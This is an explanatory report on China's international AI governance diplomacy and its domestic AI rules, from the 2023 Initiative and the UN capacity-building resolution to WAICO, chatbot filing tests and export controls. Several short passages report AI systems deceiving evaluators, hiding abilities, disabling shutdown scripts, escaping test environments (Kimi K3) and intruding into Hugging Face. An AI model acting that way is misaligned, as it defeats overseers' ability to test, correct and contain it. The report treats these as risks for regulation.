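# China's government on international AI governance bodies and national AI regulation

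## The first statement of China's position abroad, 2023 to 2024

China's government leaves binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) to each state. It wants international bodies to coordinate national policies, share technology with countries that lack it, and agree on principles. Chinese leaders first presented this position to a foreign audience as a full program in October 2023, two months after China's Interim Measures, which regulate generative AI services offered to the public, took effect. Nothing China signed or sponsored abroad over the following year legally required any state, including China, to regulate AI.

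### Who speaks for China, and what each kind of text binds

Several offices speak for China on AI, and some carry more weight than others. Ministries treat a proposal made in person by Xi Jinping, the president and head of the Communist Party, as settled policy. The premier, Li Qiang, runs the government's daily work and often launches its plans. For example, Li announced the proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, on behalf of the government in July 2025. Xi raised it with Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) highlights this as the first time China's "top leader" had formally put it forward at a summit of that kind.

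Below them, the foreign ministry publishes and negotiates China's positions abroad but does not regulate companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads in writing and enforcing the domestic AI rules, and it also has some part in international work. According to SESEC, a European standards office in China, a CAC bureau director proposed in November 2023 that the drafters of China's technical standards be guided by the new international principles. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, matters for industrial policy and investment. Party journals, above all the theory magazine *Qiushi*, rank last in legal authority. Their essays are not binding, but they are good evidence of which ideas the leadership is willing to air.

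The instruments differ just as much. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A resolution of the UN General Assembly is only a recommendation to governments, however many of them vote for it (though the Assembly can bind its members on internal matters such as the UN budget). A summit declaration carries even less weight, and states the shared intentions of the governments that attended and agreed to it. Between 2023 and 2024 China signed declarations, sponsored a resolution and issued its own principles, but it signed no AI treaty.

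### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI worldwide, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which has a short preamble and eleven paragraphs of suggestions. Within a week, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, ranging from technology for development to the biological weapons convention (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Circulation has no legal effect and involves no vote, but it gives other delegations an official document to cite.

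In the second paragraph, China says that anyone supplying AI products to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". Under the sovereignty principle, a Chinese company selling a model in Brazil has to follow Brazilian law, and a foreign chatbot in China has to follow Chinese law, including the law on what it may say. A later paragraph extends the idea to diplomacy, where governments should seek consensus "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under these two paragraphs, an international body could hardly impose a rule that conflicts with a member's own law.

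China also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or "social system". On that basis, it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China names no country, but the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, is the only obvious target.

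The safety provisions are brief. China proposes a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, with "tiered and category-based management", which means heavier checks for more dangerous systems. The proposal does not define the levels or specify who would run the tests and what would happen to a system that failed. It calls on "R&D entities", meaning laboratories and companies, to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it gives no international body the job of checking that they do.

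Some passages in the statement call for actions that an observer could verify: staying out of exclusive groups, lifting trade restrictions, writing a privacy law, setting up risk-based testing, and paying for training in poorer countries. Others only name values, such as a people-centered approach, AI for good, fairness, and respect for the common values of humanity. The call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI falls between the two, since almost any army would claim to have one. None of the requests comes with a deadline or a penalty. The most pointed ones are prohibitions, which would restrict Washington far more than Beijing.

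In the final paragraph, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but does not propose one itself. The text mentions coordination on development, security and governance, but not inspection, licensing or enforcement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized the text on the day of Xi's speech. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists the UN clause among the core components, along with risk-based testing, the objection to exclusive groups, and respect for national "policies and practices". It omits the paragraph on sovereignty.

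### The 2024 resolution and the Group of Friends

The Chinese researcher Zeng Yi briefed the UN Security Council on AI in July 2023. China's main effort at the UN came a year later and concerned capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with AI training, computing power, data and access to models. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the China-sponsored resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024).

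The draft issued by the UN General Assembly on 25 June listed 28 sponsors, including Zambia, Pakistan, Egypt, Indonesia, Cuba and Iran, but no members of the G7 or the European Union. By adoption, the number had passed 140, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. The United States supported the resolution. That March, China had supported an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, joining the sponsors at the last minute, according to Bloomberg (2024). Fu Cong, Zhang's successor as ambassador, called the two texts complementary, saying that the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one was about capacity.

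Most of the resolution's fifteen operative paragraphs urge action without requiring it. Six begin with "calls upon" and five with "encourages". The resolution asks governments to include AI in their development plans, widen access to infrastructure and skills, hold training courses, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that lets the technology's owner refuse. Only the last paragraph gives a named official a definite task. It requests that the Secretary-General report, "within existing resources" and so without new money, on the challenges developing countries face. The resolution does not cover military AI.

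The resolution is milder than the Initiative, and parts of it differ in kind. It does not use the word "sovereignty"; the nearest equivalents are references to countries' "national needs, policies and priorities". Where the Initiative objects to coercive measures, the resolution only expresses concern about actions "inconsistent with international law" and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Fu used that call the same day to attack a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The resolution also refers repeatedly to human rights and gender equality, which the Initiative barely mentions or omits. Because the resolution needed the assent of 193 states, China had to accept language from others. Fu said China had hoped to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the Assembly endorsed a "central and coordinating role" only in development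 cooperation.

China then built a small diplomatic vehicle around the resolution. At a meeting it hosted with Zambia on 25 September 2024, it announced an action plan for capacity-building to representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. China also proposed that the two countries set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. In UN practice a "group of friends" is an informal circle of states with a shared interest. It has no power to make rules. UN Web TV's page for *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes the session, which China and Zambia chaired that December, as a follow-up to the resolution. (The order of events matters a little, because some accounts credit the Group with tabling the resolution, which came five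 months before the Group first met.)

The United States, Britain and France sent representatives to the Group's launch, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. More than 70 countries came to an event in May 2025, according to CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and attending a meeting does not imply endorsement. Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese official language, sees more in the Group's name, noting that "friendship" in Party diplomacy generally implies accommodating China's core interests. That may describe Beijing's hopes for the Group, but the American and British diplomats can hardly have thought they were agreeing to it by attending.

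### Declarations signed and declined

The AI summits, a series of meetings outside the UN, began in November 2023, when Britain gathered 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. China signed the resulting declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study those risks together and to build their own national policies, which might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that fits Beijing's own position. Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that China would contribute to an international mechanism on AI safety, and Reuters quoted Wu repeating the Initiative's line on equal rights to develop and use AI. The delegation also asked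 for more representation of developing countries, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

Six months later, in Seoul, China took part in the ministers' talks, but The Independent reported that it did not sign their statement. Beijing does not appear to have explained why. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than Bletchley. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and to have their AI safety institutes share evaluation data and develop testing guidelines. Perhaps China did not want a small group, led by American allies, to set those thresholds. Concern for sovereignty alone is a poor explanation, because the Seoul statement also left the frameworks for managing risk to the ministers'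 "respective jurisdictions". China's absence from the separate leaders' declaration means little, because the organizers had invited it only to the ministers' day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

China again joined an international statement on AI in Paris in February 2025. HRD listed it among the signatories in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, and Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. In New Delhi a year later, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that Fortune (2026) called thin on binding commitments. The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted there presents its programs as voluntary and refers to cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty".

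China's support also broke off partway through a separate series of summits, on military AI. China backed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023 but declined the "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries endorsed in Seoul in September 2024 (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). The blueprint was not legally binding either. Asked about the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's principles. She referred reporters to the Initiative but gave no reason for the refusal (Fox News, 2024). Neither China nor the United States endorsed the text of the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, which had 40 endorsements when RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reviewed it.

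None of these texts was binding, so whether a text is binding does not predict if China will sign it. How general the text is predicts this somewhat better, as China has tended to accept general statements and to hold back when a smaller group moves on to specifics. The forum may also matter. In July 2024, two months before China declined the Seoul blueprint, Fu told reporters that China was in "broad support" of the idea of a General Assembly resolution on military AI. With so few cases and no stated reasons, these explanations are guesses.

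### Why the United Nations

China belongs neither to the G7, the group of seven rich democracies that issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, nor to the OECD, the organization of mostly rich market economies whose AI principles date from 2019. It would have to accept rules from either body as an outsider. Fu gave a more general reason for preferring the UN, calling it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". The claim has substance, since three African states took part at Bletchley, while all 54 have a seat in the General Assembly. African states are also the kind that sponsor Chinese resolutions, so working through the UN serves Beijing's interests as well as its stated principle.

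Critics point out that only governments vote in the Assembly, whereas engineers, companies and campaigners also had a say in the bodies that developed the internet's technical rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing was always wary of the internet arrangement and sees AI governance as a means of "entrenching state control" rather than of protecting individual liberties. In Basu's account, Beijing favors the UN because it "increasingly believes it can control" that body, and China's training programs and diplomacy serve the same purpose, the programs by spreading Chinese technology and the diplomacy by making the state-centered model respectable.

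Basu is right that a forum of governments gives less room to people who have grievances against their governments. The Initiative welcomes companies, "civil organizations" and individuals, but it does not give them a vote. Basu's claim about control is weaker. Its main example is the 2024 resolution, which Basu describes as connecting AI with national sovereignty, but the resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty" and affirms human rights several times. Basu also concedes that developing countries have not fully embraced China's vision, and that many of them still see value in human rights safeguards even though they use Chinese AI products and attend the seminars.

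A less ambitious explanation is that giving the Assembly a central role carries very little risk for a government that wants to decide its own binding AI rules, because the Assembly works slowly, usually by consensus, and can only make recommendations. This explanation does not require China to believe it can control the Assembly.

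## Binding AI rules inside China, 2023 to 2026

China had no unified national AI law as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Companies must instead follow narrower regulations, most of which the CAC wrote for a single kind of service, and older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. These rules strictly limit what a chatbot may tell the public, but they place far fewer duties on a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house.

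### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain the central text. Article 2 limits them to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and let its own staff use it, without being subject to the Measures.

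Most of the duties concern content. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. The article also includes duties to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and reputation, and improve transparency. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, compares these duties with the OECD's AI principles. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as if it had produced the content itself. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

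Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity," which regulators interpret broadly enough to include practically every public chatbot.

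Article 20 lets the CAC have network operators block foreign services that break Chinese rules, an example of the Global AI Governance Initiative's sovereignty principle in practice. Article 6 encourages Chinese organizations to help write international rules on generative AI, but it gives no international body a say in what a Chinese service may do.

CMS found no direct reference to international standards in Chinese AI legislation, but several voluntary national standards copy them, including one on AI management systems taken from the International Organization for Standardization. Companies must follow a voluntary standard only when a regulator or a contract requires it. China also wants to write international standards itself. By November 2026 it had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*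 (2026), and had worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI.

### Releasing a chatbot

A company that has trained its own model and wants to release it as a chatbot starts by testing itself against GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic security for generative AI services. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but CMS notes that companies commonly use such standards as a reference for compliance, and an applicant seeking approval has little reason to depart from this one. A company that has only built an app on another firm's approved model can instead complete a lighter registration with the CAC's provincial office.

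The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued in February 2024. Under that document, a company must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. It then draws at least 1,000 of these questions to test the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must pass.

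Two more sets, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One consists of questions the chatbot should decline, and it must decline at least 95% of them. The other covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the chatbot may decline no more than 5% of those questions, so the company cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

The company sends its results to the provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement. The office runs its own tests and forwards the file to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the service receives a number, which it has to display. The company also files a description of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the main procedure, and the CAC has updated its public list since.

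This is officially called "filing", but it is in effect a license, because a public chatbot without a number risks removal by the CAC. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, from April to June 2025, regulators took down more than 3,500 AI products and over 960,000 pieces of content, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

### Labels, cybersecurity and companions

In March 2025 the CAC and other agencies issued measures on labeling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. According to HSF Kramer, AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms that spread content must check for the labels, app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical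 details.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks higher than any of these measures but requires less of AI developers. The amendment added the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure, ethical norms and safety oversight. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, found no mechanism in the article for carrying out these commitments. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research organization Concordia AI, concluded that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

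Other changes to the law have more force. Fines now reach 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million for individuals, and the authorities can freeze the assets of people abroad who endanger China's networks. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report any "relatively major" incident within four hours. Inside Privacy gives the examples of a leak affecting a million people and a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. An AI company would have to report a leak of that size, but a model's deception of its testers in a laboratory would probably not meet either threshold.

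On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compared them with the draft of December 2025 and found them more lenient on companies but stricter on anything aimed at children. Article 2 now limits the rules to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and exempts educational tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Article 13 instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14, by contrast, requires parental consent for users under 14 and bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors.

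The sequence suggests that the CAC prefers to wait until a product reaches the public, publish draft rules, and then drop the requirements that companies say they cannot meet at scale.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. It entered official texts through the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, of September 2024, TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies this as the first such explicit scenario in a Chinese framework.

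In September 2025, TC260 released Version 2.0, which added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Its countermeasures were less developed than its warnings. Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the attention to criminals misusing open-source models but called the proposed remedy, stronger assessment of security flaws, unsatisfying. However, AI Safety in China reported that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

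The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the government released in Jinan on 14 September 2026, describes some of this as already happening. In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it helps to build better AI. TC260 lists taking system privileges without permission, deceiving evaluators and hiding real abilities among the risks inherent in models. In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", it cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also includes safety guidelines for model developers and an appendix on managing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

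All three versions are advisory, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same chapter that covers loss of control. The CAC's joint guidelines on agents, issued in May 2026, come closer to regulation. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and reserve the final decision for the user.

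TC260's advice can later feed into a national standard, as its 2024 test questions did. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing into new binding law. That seems right for the risks of advanced models, but less so for AI-content labels and AI companions, where the CAC did write binding rules.

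TC260 also writes in the framework that it wants WAICO to help coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and that it hopes for a global framework with broad consensus. It lists the laws, monitoring and emergency response under a separate principle and does not put an international body in charge of them.

### The planned AI law and the court's opinion

The government has been preparing an AI law for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a draft in its 2023 work plan, and the legislature's 2024 and 2025 agendas mention AI projects. But as of December 2025, CMS knew of no official text.

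Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a comprehensive statute of about 30 pages. On 9 April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would state principles and leave details to later regulations. It would ban some uses outright, such as manipulating minors and unlawful mass surveillance, and classify others as high-risk, including AI in courts, hiring and health care. It would also limit the state's own use of AI. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media that month argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a systematic law and that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes this fast.

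On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (Zhou, 2026, *How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs*). Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and "sandboxes" in which companies could try out products under relaxed supervision. The agency would get companies to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. Wang gave no date, and the agency does not pass laws, so the announcement shows the direction of policy but creates no legal duties yet.

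Sina Finance's *AI safety challenges require all countries to face them together* (2026) quotes Wang calling for international cooperation through shared safety standards, coordinated regulation, and joint work on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response. Wang mentioned that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international incident. This was probably the July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its investigation. Wang did not suggest that an international body should license models or punish companies.

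On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. It draws on the Civil Code and other existing laws because, according to the court's announcement (2026), China has no dedicated AI law. Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, so a person harmed by an AI system must normally show that the developer, provider or user failed to take proper care. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang, in Legal Daily's *Translating the rules* (2026), says judges should weigh factors including how autonomous the system was, how great the risk was, and whether anyone could technically have prevented the harm. Self-driving cars and other physical products come under product liability instead.

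The court wanted to spare a young industry "excessive" liability, according to People's Daily's report on the opinion (2026). An AI service that generates defamatory content becomes liable if it fails to act after the victim notifies it. According to People's Court Daily's *People first, AI for good* (2026), developers who give away code and disclose its functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether. These rules are workable for ordinary disputes over cloned voices or price discrimination. They do less about rare and very large harms, since a court steps in only after the damage and a victim may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

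### Duties on frontier models

China strictly regulates the public release of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Few other governments make a company test a chatbot on thousands of questions before launch. But the 31 risks behind those questions concern the content of answers, and a model can give acceptable answers while being dangerous in other ways that questions about forbidden topics are poor at detecting. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

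Chinese law places fewer requirements on AI systems before they are released. Rules on personal data and cybersecurity apply in laboratories as they do elsewhere. The main duty aimed specifically at AI research dates from 2 April 2026, when the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review. According to AI Safety in China, universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The final text dropped a phrase that had limited the duty to places "where conditions permit". CMS lists the activities of special concern, including models that can mobilize the public and highly autonomous systems for safety-critical uses.

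This is the best evidence for the strict reading, because the duty begins before a product exists. The evidence is weaker because an organization reviews its own projects or hires a service center to do so. The reviews also depend heavily on technical standards for assessing risk, which two state-linked institutes were only planning to write that spring. In August the ministry was still organizing trials in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

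China strictly regulates the public release of AI but only lightly regulates the development of frontier models. Surveys of the rules by CMS and HSF Kramer list no duty to tell the government about a large training run, test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders inspect it. Chinese standards allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, but The Straits Times found no Chinese proposal for independent monitors inside AI companies. The incident reporting that Wang promised could close part of this gap if the new law makes it compulsory and extends it to models in development.

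### Limits on exporting model weights

The government has recently begun to treat AI models themselves as exports to control. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. In the summer of 2026, officials privately discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. Gradient Flow's blog post *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reported signs of a graded system, and noted that Beijing might hesitate to go further because open models carry Chinese technical standards into the Global South.

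The draft that followed on 16 October was milder than the talks had suggested. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited ones include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. They also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a license.

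Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce ministry explains the revision of the export catalogue* that installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but providing access through a website, app or programming interface would not, because the model stays where it is. Open-source releases would get automatic licenses, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. AI Safety in China headlined its October brief on the draft "not the end of open weight".

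The catalogue is still a draft, and the public could comment on it until 15 November, but the registration requirement is already binding. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, according to the Ministry of Commerce (2026).

The ministry's spokesperson justified the controls partly as a way to keep AI "under human control" and said they targeted no country. But they are hard to reconcile with China's complaints about other governments. In September, TC260's third framework had listed foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. China's controls are narrower than US chip restrictions, at least in draft, but both rest on the claim that a state may withhold technology for its own security.

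The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Members could expect faster treatment, but the ministry in Beijing would still decide whether a restricted model could be exported.

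## The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 to 2026

On 26 July 2025, at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a set of thirteen non-binding recommendations addressed to "all parties". The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 states agreed by treaty to create it. WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the plan, but China has described its work as training, technology sharing and common standards, which leaves the supervision of AI companies to national governments.

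### The thirteen points

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan came out in the conference's name and lists no signatories. Many of its sentences begin with "We need to", and "we" can include governments, companies, research institutes and individual citizens, so it is often unclear who should do what.

Nine of the points mainly concern building AI and spreading its use. The Action Plan calls on governments and companies to build power supplies, networks and data centers faster, to bring AI into farms, factories, schools and hospitals, and to remove "technology barriers" between countries. It says public agencies should lead in adopting reliable AI and regularly assess its safety, and developers should form open-source communities across borders. It also calls on countries to explore a global platform for sharing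 data and to agree on standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.

Point 12, on capacity-building, comes closest to giving particular states a task. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries through joint laboratories, training programs, shared data sets and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition is the plan's most practical idea for connecting national systems. Under it, one country accepts another's test results, so a Chinese model that had passed at home might not need retesting in Zambia, though each country would still decide whose tests to trust.

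Some of the plan's wording allows for controls. It calls for a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, without specifying who decides what is lawful or sensitive. China's draft export controls of October 2026 therefore do not clearly contradict the plan.

Point 8 supports the existing standards organizations: the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It calls on national standards bodies to talk to each other more, and on industry to help speed up work on security and ethics.

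The plan covers safety in one point, the tenth. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, heavier controls on riskier systems, and ways to trace AI services to make misuse harder. It also calls for countries to share information about threats and develop their emergency response. The stated goal is a "widely recognized safety governance framework", but the plan does not specify who would write it or what developers would have to do under it.

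Point 11 names the UN as the "main channel" for helping developing countries catch up and building a fair system of digital governance, while respecting national sovereignty. It also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Point 13 invites companies, think tanks and researchers to exchange views across borders.

The plan sets no limit on the size or capability of models, and no threshold beyond which a developer must stop or ask permission. It contains no deadlines, budget, inspections or penalties, and leaves out military AI. It also softens two of the sharper passages in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The line about technology barriers replaces the attack on "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and a general reference to "controllability" replaces the demand that AI always remain under human control. The plan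 does not mention human rights, which the General Assembly's 2024 resolution mentioned repeatedly.

### From Li's proposal to 38 founding members

The Action Plan does not mention WAICO, and Li's proposal left most details open. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University. In June 2026, when officials in Beijing presented a white paper on global governance, CGTN (2026) reported that China was speeding up preparations and called the project a response to the Global South's demand to close the digital divide.

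Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other states. Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. At least one more must have followed, because foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun counted 38 founding members on 9 November. Guo did not name the latest member in the remarks carried by the business news site Yicai (2026).

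The standards office SESEC lists the first 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, as well as three European countries, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. Nor did India, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half the world's territory and population. Ordinary population figures put their share of the world's people closer to two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

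### What the agreement sets up

The agreement creates an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organization aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to SESEC, any state can join. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies or campaign groups, although the Action Plan had called for an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model".

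SESEC gives three priorities: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. To these RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds the harmonizing of technical standards and work to make different countries' systems compatible. (RCC is a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, and six of its members signed on the first day.)

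The agreement is a treaty that binds its members, so it goes further legally than China's earlier declarations. But neither SESEC's outline nor the foreign ministry's account includes any power to inspect a laboratory, approve a model or punish a member. Such powers would be surprising, because SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty among the agreement's principles.

Much would depend on how the Council votes and who pays, but neither account covers these matters or the terms for withdrawal. A consensus rule would let any member block a standard it disliked, while majority voting would let China overcome a few objections if it had enough allies. If Beijing covers most of the costs, it could have great influence under either rule.

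The agreement was almost certainly not in force in early November 2026. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The one-sentence ratification decision contains no reservations. On 9 November, Guo said China was the first to ratify and described WAICO as still in preparation. The other members had signed but still had to complete their own procedures.

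### Xi's speech and pledges

Xi opened the 2026 conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to Caixin Global, China will give developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. It will set up centers for cooperation on AI applications with six regional and political blocs, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also install Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

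Unlike most of the Action Plan, these pledges are specific enough for outsiders to check. They are also modest. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than 30 for each of the other WAICO members even if they receive all of them. A few thousand trained officials and engineers could still matter in countries with few AI specialists, particularly if they later write their countries' rules.

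Xi separately promised that China would improve its own laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to Caixin Global. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that he also called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems. None of these reported measures gives WAICO a role in approving or supervising Chinese models.

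Chatham House also argues that China's talk of keeping AI under human control "effectively means" control by Party bodies such as the CAC. This fairly describes who regulates AI in China, but the domestic AI Safety Governance Framework also covers the risk of humans losing control of AI, which would be a problem under any government.

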